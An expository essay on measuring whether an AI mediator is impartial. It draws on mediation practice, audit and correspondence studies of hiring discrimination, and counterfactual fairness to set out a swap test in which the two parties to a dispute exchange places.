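# Testing an AI mediator's impartiality by swapping the parties

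## AI mediators and the meaning of impartiality

An AI mediator is a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) that helps the parties to a dispute reach a settlement. It summarises what each side has said, asks questions, proposes terms and drafts agreements, but has no power to bind anyone. A party considering using one will want to know whether it would favour the other side. In a swap test, the tester checks this by giving the model the same dispute twice, with the parties exchanged the second time, and comparing the results.

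Suppose a Danish shipyard delivers a ferry late to a Greek operator, and the model proposes a discount of 8 per cent. In the second version, the Greek company is the late shipyard and the Danish company is the operator. The swap changes only the parties' roles, meaning their positions in the dispute as late supplier or waiting customer. If the model now proposes a discount of 12 per cent, and its answers to the same version do not normally vary that much, then the names affected the discount.

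### What a mediator does, and where favour can enter

The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012), written mainly for people who mediate wars and disputes between states, defines mediation as a process in which a third party helps others, with their consent, to develop agreements acceptable to all of them. The parties can refuse the mediator, reject a proposal or walk out. Parties to an arbitration also agree to it beforehand, but the arbitrator's decision then binds them. A judge can bind a defendant who never agreed to come to court. Bias is harder to see in a mediator because the parties sign the settlement themselves, whereas a judge or arbitrator issues a decision in their own name that the loser can read and perhaps challenge.

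Bias can also enter at many points before the parties sign a settlement. *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) uses a Canadian government guide that lists thirteen kinds of intervention, and almost any of them can favor one party. A summary can present one party's account as fact and the other's as allegation. The mediator can ask one party for proof and the other only for an opinion. The order of issues matters because a party that concedes on an apology first has nothing left to trade when a refund comes up. The guide also includes helping parties judge their alternatives to a settlement, which in practice can mean telling one of them that its case is weak. It also lists the caucus, in which the mediator meets each party privately and neither hears what the other is told.

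Favour is easiest to count in a mediator's proposals and drafting. The United Nations observes that mediators usually have wide freedom to propose procedure, while their freedom to propose substance varies. Language models seem to propose substance readily. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared an AI mediator with novice human mediators and found that the model suggested a trade-off at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the humans. In a dispute over a basketball jersey, two of the model's proposals offered the buyer a full refund for returning the jersey, with the buyer paying for return shipping. Readers can't tell from the proposals alone whether that term is fair or whether the model favours sellers, or this seller in particular.

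Three facts about language models affect any attempt to find out. First, apart from what it retains from training, a model's only information about a dispute is its prompt, the text that its operator and the parties give it. Second, it generates its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece at random from a weighted list of likely continuations. A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely ones come up, and at the temperature of 1 that Hale and Gratch used, the same prompt can produce a different proposal each time. Third, researchers who need to score thousands of answers often use a second large language model (LLM), called an LLM judge. The quality of such judges' ratings can vary even within one study. In the jersey experiment, the scoring model's ratings of anger correlated with those of human raters at 0.58, but its ratings of fear correlated at 0.03, which is almost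 no correlation.

### Where AI does this work now

MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* summarises a framework by Jared Curhan and Jonathan Gratch that places AI in front of a negotiator as an agent, beside the negotiator as a coach, behind the team as support, or between the parties as a mediator. Demanding impartiality between the parties makes sense only for the mediator, since a coach, for example, is supposed to be on one side.

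In the jersey experiment, a human seller and a buyer played by GPT-4o argued over a refund, two hostile reviews and an apology. A GPT-5 mediator could step in in 55 disputes, a novice human could in 50, and 59 had no mediator. The AI mediator's messages lowered the sellers' negative emotion (from 0.24 to 0.18 on the scoring model's scale), while the human mediators' messages had no significant effect. Talks collapsed in 47 per cent of the AI-mediated disputes, 58 per cent of the human-mediated ones and 54 per cent of those without a mediator. These differences could easily be due to chance.

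Hale and Gratch prompted the model to be "neutral" but did not test whether it was. Their design could not have settled the question, because every buyer was a program and every seller was a person. They could not have distinguished a bias toward sellers from a bias toward humans.

Earlier studies asked people to rate a model's messages. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, by Hale, Kim and colleagues, 71 of 106 raters preferred the model's intervention to a novice's. Tan and colleagues asked about impartiality directly. Their evaluators compared messages from GPT-4o and from people without knowing which were which. On every measure, including neutrality and impartiality, they rated the model's messages as equal to or better than the human ones in at least 80 per cent of fifty invented disputes. Neither the human writers nor the evaluators had mediation experience. A larger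 problem is that someone reading one dispute can notice a scolding tone but cannot know what the model would have written if the names had been swapped.

The broadest test so far uses simulated parties instead of people. Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, had AI agents search the web for real conflicts and turn them into forty scenarios across eight domains, from purchases to international disputes. They kept a scenario only if the simulated parties failed to settle it three times in a row without help. They then tested eight models as mediators and measured how much of the remaining disagreement each one removed. An LLM judge scored agreement on each topic, and the average was expressed as a number between 0 and 1. If the same parties reach 0.4 without a mediator and 0.6 with one, the mediator has removed a third of the remaining disagreement (0.2 out of 0.6).

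The best model, GPT-5.4-mini, closed 34.4 per cent of the gap on average. The judge's ratings correlated with those of human experts at 0.82, so the figure probably reflects a real effect. It is not an upper limit, because both commercial models tested were the small, cheap versions in their families.

Yun and colleagues gave the benchmark's simulated parties Korean, American or Chinese cultural profiles and found that mediators did slightly but systematically worse as the profiles moved away from American norms. This falls short of a test of impartiality for three reasons. First, the mediator never saw the profiles, only how the parties talked, in English. The result therefore concerns how well models handle different styles of arguing, and a model might react quite differently to the word "Chinese" in a prompt. Second, the score measures how much the parties agreed but not who gave way,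 so a mediator could score well by leaning on whichever side was easier to move. Third, the benchmark had only three mixed pairings, such as Korean with American, and a swap test would need six, because each pairing has to be run again with the roles reversed.

Arbitration is further along in practice. The American Arbitration Association announced in November 2025 that its AI arbitrator was available for two-party construction disputes without live witnesses (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Both parties must opt in. The system summarises their submissions, the parties check the summaries, and the system then analyses the evidence and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the award. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), by May 2026 the system handled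 claims of up to $25,000, and no court had yet ruled on whether such an award is enforceable.

The human reviewer is a safeguard against a misread contract but a weaker one against partiality, because the arbitrator, like the raters, never sees the case with the parties swapped. The parties can correct the summaries but do not see the draft award, according to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. The National Law Review reports that critics also worry arbitrators will rely too heavily on the draft.

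None of these works describes an AI mediator in use between governments or between rival AI developers. The closest is the international domain in SoCRATES, which has five scenarios in which language models play every part. The eight mediators closed an average of 22 per cent of the gap in these scenarios, against 41 per cent in disputes over purchases. Evidence about buyers and sellers therefore seems a poor guide to how well a model would mediate between states, and it may be an equally poor guide to how fairly the model would do so.

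### Impartiality and its near relations

A mediator is impartial if it never favours a party because of who that party is. This definition is narrow, and people often use the word to mean more.

Impartiality is different from neutrality about outcomes. The United Nations states that impartiality "is not synonymous with neutrality", since its mediators must uphold certain universal principles and may need to tell the parties so. For example, a mediator who refuses to help draft an agreement that permits attacks on civilians is not neutral about its contents, but she is still impartial if she would refuse whichever side had asked for the clause.

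Proposing equal shares doesn't show that a mediator is impartial either. If the shipyard in the earlier example can show that the operator changed the design halfway through, a fair proposal may give the operator nothing, and a mediator who always splits the difference rewards whoever opens with the most inflated claim. Equal treatment during the talks raises a harder problem when the parties differ in strength. Svensson (2013), in *Research on Bias in Mediation*, points out that treating a government and a rebel group even-handedly can undermine the weaker side, while helping the weaker side looks like partisanship. Norway supported the peace organisation of the Tamil Tigers while mediating in Sri Lanka, and much of the Sinhalese majority concluded that Norway had taken sides. Under the narrow definition, a mediator can give a weaker party extra help and still be impartial, as long as any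 equally weak party would have received the same help.

An independent mediator has no money at stake and no ties to either side. The United Nations treats the absence of a material interest as part of impartiality, and independence is good evidence of impartiality, but each can exist without the other. An article published by CIArb, a professional body for arbitrators and mediators, notes that bias may sway a mediator who is unaware of it. Such a mediator may have no stake in the dispute. A language model owns no shares in the shipyard, but it may have picked up a low opinion of Greek or Danish shipyards from its training text.

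Finally, a mediator's acceptability depends on the parties. They may accept a mediator they know to be partial because it has influence they need, or reject an impartial one because they do not believe it is impartial. The United Nations warns that a process can fail because people perceive it as biased, whether or not it is. A swap test can provide evidence about a mediator's impartiality, but the parties still decide whether the mediator is acceptable.

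### The case for a biased mediator

Some scholars of international relations doubt that impartiality is worth having in a mediator. In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) uses game theory to make the sharpest version of this argument, which concerns a mediator's warning to one party that the other will fight unless it gets a concession.

In Kydd's model, two players divide a pie of size 1. Player 1 is content with the present division but does not know whether player 2 is willing to fight over it. In his worked example, player 1 holds 0.6 of the pie and would win a war with probability 0.4. She can leave player 2 with the present 0.4 or raise that share to as much as 0.6, which is enough to prevent war even with an opponent for whom fighting costs nothing. The mediator has information about player 2's resolve, which may be wrong, and can pass it on or lie about it.

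Let *b* be the mediator's bias toward player 1. If the players settle and player 1 keeps a share *x*, the mediator's payoff is *bx*. If they fight, it is 0.4*b* − *c*, where *c* is the mediator's loss from war. When *b* = 0, she is indifferent between settlements and only wants to avoid war. Telling player 1 that the opponent is resolved never makes war more likely and often makes it less likely, because player 1 responds with a bigger offer. An unbiased mediator will therefore say this whether or not she believes it, and player 1, knowing this, ignores her. A mediator with a positive *b* dislikes needless concessions by player 1, so player 1 has reason to listen when she advises one. But if her bias is too strong, she will hide a real threat in the hope of keeping player 1's share large.

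Kydd illustrates the point with two cases. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, whose sympathies were with Britain, had an envoy tell Argentina's ruler that the British would fight for the Falklands. It was true, and General Galtieri did not believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin took Belgrade the message that NATO was preparing a ground invasion, and Slobodan Milosevic, who regarded Russia as a friend, accepted NATO's terms. (Kydd acknowledges a rival reading, on which Russia had by then stopped backing Milosevic and the invasion threat mattered little.)

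The statistical evidence comes mostly from civil wars. Svensson examined mediation in internal conflicts between 1989 and 2003 and found that mediators biased toward the government were especially effective at producing settlements. In *Who Brings Which Peace?* (2009), he argues that neutral mediators want the war over and so hurry the parties into weaker agreements, while biased ones hold out for terms that protect their side. Agreements brokered by biased mediators more often included power-sharing and security guarantees from third parties. He still sees a role for neutral mediators, for instance in starting talks or working alongside biased ones. An essay in E-International Relations objects that this research judges mediation almost entirely by the agreements it produces. Svensson acknowledges the drawback that mediators close to a government tend to secure amnesties for it.

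Less of this carries over to a language model than it might seem. Svensson's biased mediators succeed partly because they can protect their side and "deliver" it, bringing an ally to the table and holding it to its word. That takes leverage, which a state or company behind a model might have but the model itself does not. Kydd's argument carries over better. If a developer trained a mediator purely to maximise agreements, well-informed parties would have the same reason to discount its warnings as they have to discount those of Kydd's unbiased peacemaker.

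But Kydd's mechanism works only when the parties know which side the mediator favours. Milosevic could give weight to a Russian warning because he thought he knew which side Russia favoured. If the bias is hidden, the favoured party does not know it has reason to believe the mediator, and the other party does not know to discount the advice, ask for a second mediator with the opposite bias, or refuse mediation. A language model's bias may be unknown even to the company that built it, and the company cannot disclose that bias until somebody has measured it.

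## From audit studies and counterfactual fairness to tests of a mediator

Economists and sociologists used audit studies to measure undisclosed bias long before language models existed. In an audit study, researchers send employers or landlords matched applicants who differ in race, sex or a similar trait, and compare the responses. The swap test applies the same idea to the parties in a dispute, and it is open to several of the objections critics have raised against audit studies. The evidence for those objections comes from jobs and housing, and some of it matters less for a mediator than for an employer.

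### Fictitious applicants

In some early audit studies, researchers matched pairs of testers on height, dialect and dress, trained them for several days and sent them to job interviews. Critics objected that training cannot remove every difference between two people, and that the testers knew what the study was looking for and might act accordingly. Researchers can avoid both problems with a correspondence study, in which the applicants exist only on paper.

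In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 invented résumés in reply to about 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They took first names from Massachusetts birth certificates, choosing those far more common in one race than the other, and asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race behind each name. They dropped names, such as Jerome, that people did not associate with the expected race. To most advertisements they sent four different résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave a Black-sounding name to one of the stronger and one of the weaker résumés. The two groups of applicants therefore had the same qualifications on average.

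Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45 per cent of those with Black-sounding names. A white-sounding name raised the chance of a callback by about as much as eight more years of experience did. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent for white applicants but only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent for Black applicants, and the second increase could easily be due to chance.

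These results describe employers as a group and are weak evidence about any one of them. For 83 per cent of the advertisements, no applicant got a callback. Employers favoured the white applicants in 111 cases and the Black applicants in 46. But the study cannot show which of the 111 employers discriminated, because no employer received the same résumé under both names. An employer who called Emily and not Lakisha may have preferred Emily's résumé.

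Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, came closer to identifying which companies discriminate by sending each one many applications. They sent 83,643 applications to 108 large companies, for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, all in different counties. They planned to send four pairs of applications for each job, with one Black-sounding and one white-sounding name in each pair. The companies contacted 25.1 per cent of the white applicants and 23.0 per cent of the Black applicants within 30 days. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Because they sent an average of more than 700 applications per company, the researchers could identify 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and they expected to be wrong about at most about one of them.

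On average, the companies in their study contacted men and women about equally often, but only because some favoured men and others favoured women. A mediator could likewise favour one country in trade disputes and its opponent in fishing disputes, and a tester who pooled the two kinds of dispute would miss both biases.

### When equal averages still produce a gap

In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised an objection that applies even to a perfectly run correspondence study. Neumark's *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012) formalizes the objection and offers a correction.

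An employer sees only some of the qualities that make a good worker and has to guess the rest. Suppose employers believe that Black and white applicants are equally good on average in the unseen qualities, but that white applicants vary more. If the researcher sends out weak résumés, an applicant is worth interviewing only if the unseen qualities are unusually good. Employers will expect that more often among white applicants and call more of them, even though they think neither group is better on average. If the résumés are strong, employers only need to avoid applicants whose unseen qualities are unusually bad. They will expect that more often among white applicants too, so they will call more Black applicants.

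In Neumark's model the chance of a callback is

Φ((*βx* + *γ* − *c*) / *σ*)

where *x* is the quality of the résumé, *β* is how much that quality counts, *c* is the employer's standard and *σ* is the spread of the unseen part. The discriminatory penalty *γ* is zero for white applicants and negative for Black applicants if employers discriminate against them. Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution, or bell curve. Set *β* to 1, *c* to 0 and *γ* to 0 for everyone, so that there is no penalty at all, and use the spreads from Neumark's simulations, 1.5 for white applicants and 1 for Black applicants. With a weak résumé (*x* = −1), employers call 25 per cent of the white applicants and 16 per cent of the Black applicants. With a strong one (*x* = 1), they call 75 per cent of the white applicants and 84 per cent of the Black applicants. The same mechanism can hide a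 real penalty.

Neumark's correction uses the fact that the formula divides résumé quality by the spread, so a better résumé improves the chance of a callback less in a group with a wider spread. A researcher who has sent résumés of varying quality can measure how much quality helped each group, work out the ratio of the two spreads, and then solve for the penalty. This requires that the unseen part follows a bell curve, that employers apply a fixed standard, and that a given qualification counts equally for both groups. If employers gave Black applicants less credit for the same honours or experience, the researcher would mistake that for a wider spread. Neumark can partly check this last assumption, because a difference in spread should shrink the effect of every qualification by the same proportion, but the check can't detect employers who give Black applicants proportionally less credit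 for every qualification.

The correction strengthened Bertrand and Mullainathan's conclusion when Neumark applied it to their data. He estimated that the unseen part varied 15 to 37 per cent more for Black applicants, which would have helped them if the résumés were modest. Removing this advantage raised the estimated penalty from about 3 percentage points to between 5.4 and 8.6. These estimates are rough, with standard errors of about 4 points, and the difference in spread could be due to chance.

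In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich (2019) applied the correction to all ten studies they could find with suitable data. The four housing studies still showed discrimination, but in the six labour-market studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some of these changes may reflect the correction's lower precision, since an estimate can lose significance without getting smaller.

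In a test of a mediator, this objection matters more for the size and direction of the effect than for whether the model is impartial. If a model gives a weak claim more credit when a Danish company makes it, because it treats Danish companies' undisclosed evidence as more variable, it is still treating the company differently because of who it is. An economist may want to separate that from prejudice, but on a narrow definition of impartiality both count as favour. However, a tester who used only weak claims could report that a model favours Danish companies when the same model would disfavour them if their claims were strong.

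Testers can guard against this by varying the strength of the claim and by asking for amounts rather than verdicts. The distortion arises because the decision to offer an interview is a yes-or-no choice made against a standard. In Neumark's model, it disappears for a continuous outcome such as a wage offer, where a difference in spread has no effect if the averages are equal. A proposed percentage discount is closer to a wage offer, while advice to accept or reject a settlement is closer to an interview decision.

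### What else a name tells the reader

Another objection is that an employer who reads "Latoya" may infer a poor background as well as a race, and may be reacting to the background. The names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study did differ in social background. In Massachusetts, 92 per cent of the white girls with one of the study's names had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 61 per cent of the Black girls.

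Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore compared names within each race and sex. If employers were reacting to class, names given by better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks. They received slightly fewer in all four groups, though none of the correlations was statistically significant. Among the nine Black women's names, Aisha was given by the best-educated mothers and had the lowest callback rate, 2.2 per cent, while Latonya was given by the least-educated mothers and had a rate of 9.1 per cent. If employers had assumed that Black applicants were poor, a better address should also have helped them more than it helped white applicants, but it did not. With a larger set of names, Kline and colleagues found no differences between first names of the same race and sex beyond what chance could produce.

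These checks are evidence against the idea that employers distinguish a middle-class Black name from a poor one. Employers may still read every distinctively Black name as a sign of poverty, because comparing Black names with each other would not reveal an assumption that applies to all of them.

Readers can infer even more from the name of a company or a state, including how rich its country is and how well the courts there work, so it may be impossible to change nationality alone. A tester can at least find out whether a particular association causes a difference in treatment. If a model proposes worse terms for a Greek shipyard because it treats the yard as short of money, adding the same healthy accounts to both versions of the dispute should shrink the gap between the proposed terms. This result would suggest a remedy, but it would not excuse the model, because nothing in the original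 dispute indicated that the yard was poor.

### Counterfactual fairness

Computer scientists have asked the more ambitious question of how a decision would have come out if the person had belonged to another group all along. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that leaving race out of a formula does not make the formula fair.

"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, so the colour helps predict accidents. But people of a certain race also prefer red cars, without driving any more aggressively. An insurer that looks only at the colour will overcharge them even if it never learns anyone's race.

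To define fairness in such cases, Kusner and colleagues need a causal model, which is a set of equations for what causes what. Let *A* be the protected attribute (here, race), *X* the other things the insurer observes, and *U* the background factors that nothing else in the model causes, such as aggressiveness. Ŷ is the prediction. The notation Ŷ(*A*←*a*′, *U*) means the prediction that would have resulted if *A* had been set to *a*′ while the background factors stayed the same. The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome *y* and every alternative value *a*′,

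P(Ŷ(*A*←*a*, *U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(Ŷ(*A*←*a*′, *U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

Both sides of the equation concern the same person, whose actual attribute is *a* and whose other observed traits are *x*. The left side is the probability of each prediction as things are, and the right side is its probability had the attribute been different. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) explains informally that, given what we know about this person, we would have predicted the same had the attribute been different.

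Calculating the right side takes three steps. First, the analyst uses what is known about the person to infer the background factors, such as how aggressive this driver probably is. Second, the analyst changes the attribute in the model. Third, the analyst recalculates everything the attribute affects, including the colour of the car, and runs the prediction again.

### Replacing a word instead

Tests of language models usually use a simpler method, replacing a word that names an identity and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. Garg and colleagues (2019) called the corresponding standard counterfactual token fairness. A token is one of the pieces into which a model divides text.

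In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, for example, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and a Llama model for career advice with 30 prompts, each beginning with one of eight self-descriptions, such as a younger male immigrant professional. Neither model refused anyone, but GPT-4 hedged its advice more when the user was a younger man. The paper cites Kusner and colleagues for the design, although it changes only the description and not the other facts about the user that a different age or nationality would have changed. This hardly matters here, because the prompts contain almost no such facts.

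Disputes are full of such facts. In the late ferry example, the mediator might treat inspection certificates as evidence that the shipyard took care. If inspectors visit Greek yards less often, so that a Greek yard holds two fewer certificates than an equally careful Danish yard, then a Greek yard with three certificates is as careful as a Danish yard with five.

One mediator ignores nationality and proposes a discount of 20 per cent, less 2 percentage points for each certificate the yard holds. Another uses the same formula but credits every Greek yard with two extra certificates. They propose the following discounts for a Greek yard with three certificates, for the same yard after a tester changes "Greek" to "Danish", and for the yard as it would have been in Denmark.

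| Mediator | Greek yard, 3 certificates | Word replaced: Danish yard, 3 certificates | Counterfactual: Danish yard, 5 certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores nationality | 14% | 14% | 10% |
| Credits Greek yards with two extra certificates | 10% | 14% | 10% |

The mediator that ignores nationality passes the word-replacement test but fails the counterfactual one, because an equally careful Danish yard would have paid less. The mediator that makes the adjustment passes the counterfactual test but appears to favor Greek yards by 4 points in the word-replacement test.

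A swap test that exchanges only the names is a word-replacement test. It can show that a model reacts to the word "Greek", but it cannot detect a disadvantage the Greek yard suffers because of the certificates. It can also make a justified adjustment look like favouritism.

Counterfactual fairness would be a poor general standard for a mediator, partly because somebody has to supply the causal model. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the model's equations is a strong assumption. In the example, I simply stipulated the two missing certificates.

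In a real dispute, the parties would argue about that number as hard as they argued about the discount. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) raises the related objection that anyone applying the definition must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one close to the actual world. If the Greek yard had always been Danish, it might have had different owners and customers, and no contract for this ferry.

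The definition can also require a mediator to ignore facts that should count. Kusner and colleagues discuss a borrower who is more likely to default because prejudiced employers will not hire people of his race. On their account, a fair prediction cannot rest on the default, since race helped to cause it. That may be a reasonable rule for a lender trying not to pass on past injustice. But a mediator who applied it strictly would have to overlook part of a shipyard's delay whenever the yard's nationality had contributed to it, and the customer would bear the resulting loss.

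*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that counterfactual fairness is basically equivalent to demographic parity, which means that predictions have the same distribution in every group. Suppose the background factors are distributed alike among Greek and Danish yards. If changing a yard's nationality never changes the distribution of its proposed discounts, the two groups must receive the same discounts on average. But an impartial mediator has no reason to aim for equal averages, since one group may have broken its contracts more often.

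Kusner and colleagues allow for versions of their definition in which only some effects of the attribute may count, which is closer to what a mediator needs. The parties might agree that the delivery date counts whatever caused it, but that the number of certificates should be adjusted for how often inspections happen. A tester could then write the second version of the dispute with five certificates instead of three. The causal model would still be open to argument, but the tester would have stated the assumption so that both parties could challenge it.

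### Giving the same decision-maker both versions

Bertrand and Mullainathan could not send an employer the same résumé under two names, because the employer might have noticed. A tester can give a language model both versions of a dispute. If the tester opens a new conversation each time and switches off any feature that stores earlier ones, the model has no record of the first version when it reads the second. The tester can also run each version a hundred times and compare the two sets of answers.

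In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) argue that nobody can establish that a person was biased in a single case, but a tester can find out how a model would have answered with everything except the biasing information held constant. This let them measure how far a mention of race or gender moved a model toward "yes" on one loan application, without averaging over many applicants.

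Researchers do not always use this advantage. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues collected one answer from each model for every combination of prompt and identity, using a low temperature to reduce random variation. Their design can show average differences across the 30 prompts, but not whether the user's identity changed the answer to any particular prompt, because rerunning that prompt with the same identity might also have changed the answer.

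Researchers who study human adjudicators cannot have them decide a case again with the parties swapped and no memory of the first hearing. In 2005 Posner and de Figueiredo examined judges' votes at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears disputes between states. A researcher can compare a judge there with colleagues who heard the same case, but they may differ in legal philosophy as well as nationality. A researcher can also compare the judge's votes across cases, which differ in their facts and law. Many votes may reveal a pattern of favouring certain states, but they cannot show how the judge would have voted in one case if the parties had been reversed.

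This makes a model easier to test than a judge, but a thousand runs of one dispute are evidence only about how one model, with one set of instructions, handles that dispute. They provide little evidence about other disputes, and the tester has to repeat the work when the developer updates the model. Swap tests also often lack an advantage of correspondence studies, where researchers replied to advertisements for real jobs as they appeared, so the sample reflected the market they were studying. A tester who invents the disputes has no comparable assurance that they resemble the ones a mediator will face.

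Mediation is also harder to repeat than a single decision. Callbacks measure only the first stage of hiring, and Kline and colleagues warn that audit studies may miss bias that appears later. A swap test that stops at the mediator's first proposal may also miss later bias. Testing the later stages requires parties who respond to the proposal, and human parties would remember the first run even if the model did not. The tester can recruit new people for each run, but they will argue differently. Simulated parties can start afresh each time but may not behave as people would.

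## What is swapped, and what should stay the same

Before running a dispute a second time with the parties swapped, a tester has to decide what an impartial mediator would do. Suppose state X holds a fishing quota of 100 units a year, state Y claims part of it, and a mediator proposes 60 units for X and 40 for Y. In the second version, Y holds the quota and X claims part of it. An impartial mediator should then propose 60 units for Y and 40 for X. Each state's share changes, but the holder still gets 60 units and the claimant 40.

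### The condition

Let *x* be the dispute and *M*(*x*) the settlement that the mediator *M* proposes. Let *s* be the exchange of the parties, which turns every X into Y and every Y into X. The tester can apply *s* to a settlement as well as to a dispute, so that "60 for X and 40 for Y" becomes "60 for Y and 40 for X". An impartial mediator satisfies

*M*(*s*(*x*)) = *s*(*M*(*x*))

The tester exchanges the parties and asks the mediator for a settlement. The tester also asks for a settlement of the original case, then exchanges the parties in that settlement. The two results have to match.

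This condition is equivalent to each role getting the same result in both versions. We can write a settlement as a pair of shares, with X's share first. If *M*(*x*) = (*a*, *b*), then X gets *a* as holder and Y gets *b* as claimant. Since *s*(*M*(*x*)) = (*b*, *a*), the condition requires the mediator to propose (*b*, *a*) in the second version. Y is now the holder and gets *a*, while X is the claimant and gets *b*, so each role's share is unchanged. Conversely, if the holder gets *a* and the claimant gets *b* in both versions, the second proposal must be (*b*, *a*), which is *s*(*M*(*x*)).

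The requirement *M*(*s*(*x*)) = *M*(*x*) would be wrong, because a mediator that met it would give X 60 units whether X held the quota or was claiming part of it. The settlement would depend on the party's name rather than its role. Mathematicians have separate words for this requirement and the correct one. Chiu, Sharp and Bloem-Reddy (2024), in *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry*, call a function equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output correspondingly, and invariant in the special case where the output stays the same.

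Whether the recorded shares should change after the swap depends on how the tester lists them. Shares listed by state should switch between the two states, while shares listed by role ("holder 60, claimant 40") should stay the same because they contain no state names.

Software testers make a similar distinction. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists checks for programs that identify how two things in a text are related. Exchanging the names should not change the answer if the relation is symmetrical, as in "Anna is married to Ben", but should reverse it if the relation is asymmetrical, as in "Anna is Ben's mother". The relation between a person who holds a quota and another who claims it is asymmetrical in this sense.

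The condition applies to everything a mediator writes, including questions and summaries. If the mediator asks Y for catch records when Y is the claimant, it should ask X for them when X is the claimant.

Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, the condition has to concern probabilities. For every set *B* of possible settlements,

P(*M*(*x*) ∈ *B*) = P(*M*(*s*(*x*)) ∈ *s*(*B*))

For example, if *B* is the set of all settlements that give X at least 60 units, then *s*(*B*) is the set of all settlements that give Y at least 60. If X gets at least 60 units in 30 per cent of runs when X is the holder, Y must get at least 60 in 30 per cent of runs when Y is the holder. Chiu and colleagues define equivariance for random outputs this way.

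A mediator can make the same average offer to both parties and still treat them differently. Suppose it always offers X 56 units when X is the holder, but when Y is the holder, it offers Y 40 units half the time and 72 the other half. Both average 56 units, but Y has a 50% chance of being offered 16 units less than X would get, and the parties to a real dispute may see only one proposal.

### Exchanging names and exchanging roles

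A tester could think of the swap as exchanging the two states' names or as exchanging their roles. In a two-party dispute where X holds the quota and Y claims part of it, either exchange leaves Y holding the quota and X claiming part of it. Once the tester has also decided whose case comes first, both methods produce the same prompt, word for word.

The tester can measure two effects from the same swap. Comparing X as holder with Y as holder gives the identity effect, the change in a role's result when a different party fills it. Comparing X as holder with X as claimant gives the role effect, the change in a party's result when it switches roles. An impartial mediator can have a large role effect, since the holder may have the better case, but its identity effect should be zero.

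### Changes that are not an exchange of parties

Researchers often use the word "swap" for replacing one person with another. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of language models that sort emergency patients by urgency, changed the patient's gender and first name and kept all the clinical content. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing models' fairness, uses requests that are identical except for one marked value. Replacement is the natural test for a patient, who has no opponent to change places with. In a dispute, a tester can either replace a party or have the two parties change places, and these tests can give different results.

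Suppose there is a third state, Z, and the mediator starts with 56 units for the holder, adds 4 if the holder is X or Z, and subtracts 4 if the claimant is X or Z. With X as holder and Y as claimant, the holder gets 60. Replacing X with Z leaves the holder's share at 60, so the tester finds no bias. Exchanging X and Y lowers the share to 52. The exchange is the right test for a dispute between X and Y because it compares the two parties to that dispute.

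Replacement can still help explain a failed exchange. A gap between 60 and 52 could mean that the model favours X or that it disfavours Y. Suppose Z is a state that the model gives no special treatment. The holder's share will rise when X holds against Z if the model favours X, and when Z holds against Y if it disfavours Y. Such a Z is hard to find, because even an invented country's name may have associations for the model.

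The swap also has to be complete. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave four models neutral descriptions of historical events, each with two national viewpoints, and asked which viewpoint was correct. The models could also answer that both were wrong or equally correct. In one version, the researchers labelled each viewpoint with its country. In another, they swapped the labels, so the American viewpoint was labelled as China's and the Chinese viewpoint as America's.

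For the fourteen events between the United States and China, swapping the labels raised the share of "both incorrect or misleading" answers from 7 to 43 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and from 26 to 76 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. Salnikov and colleagues suggest that the models may have been confused. This is plausible, because only the labels were swapped, which put each country's defence of its conduct under its opponent's name. The experiment shows that attribution affects the answers, but not whether a model would treat the countries alike if their positions were really reversed. Testing that would require swapping the countries in the event description and within the viewpoints as well.

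Other manipulations leave the parties in their roles. The tester can present Y's case before X's, have Y's government rather than X's write to the mediator, or reword the prompt without changing the facts. In these tests the proposal should stay the same, with every state keeping its share.

A tester needs to vary these things separately, because they can change along with the parties without the tester noticing. Suppose the mediator gives 5 extra units to whichever side writes to it. If X's government writes the prompt when X is the holder, and Y's government writes it when Y is, the holder gains 5 units both times. The mediator passes the swap test, but if the claimant had written the prompt, the holder would have got 10 fewer units, because it would have lost its 5 extra units and given up 5 more to the claimant. A mediator that favours whoever comes first can pass the test in the same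 way.

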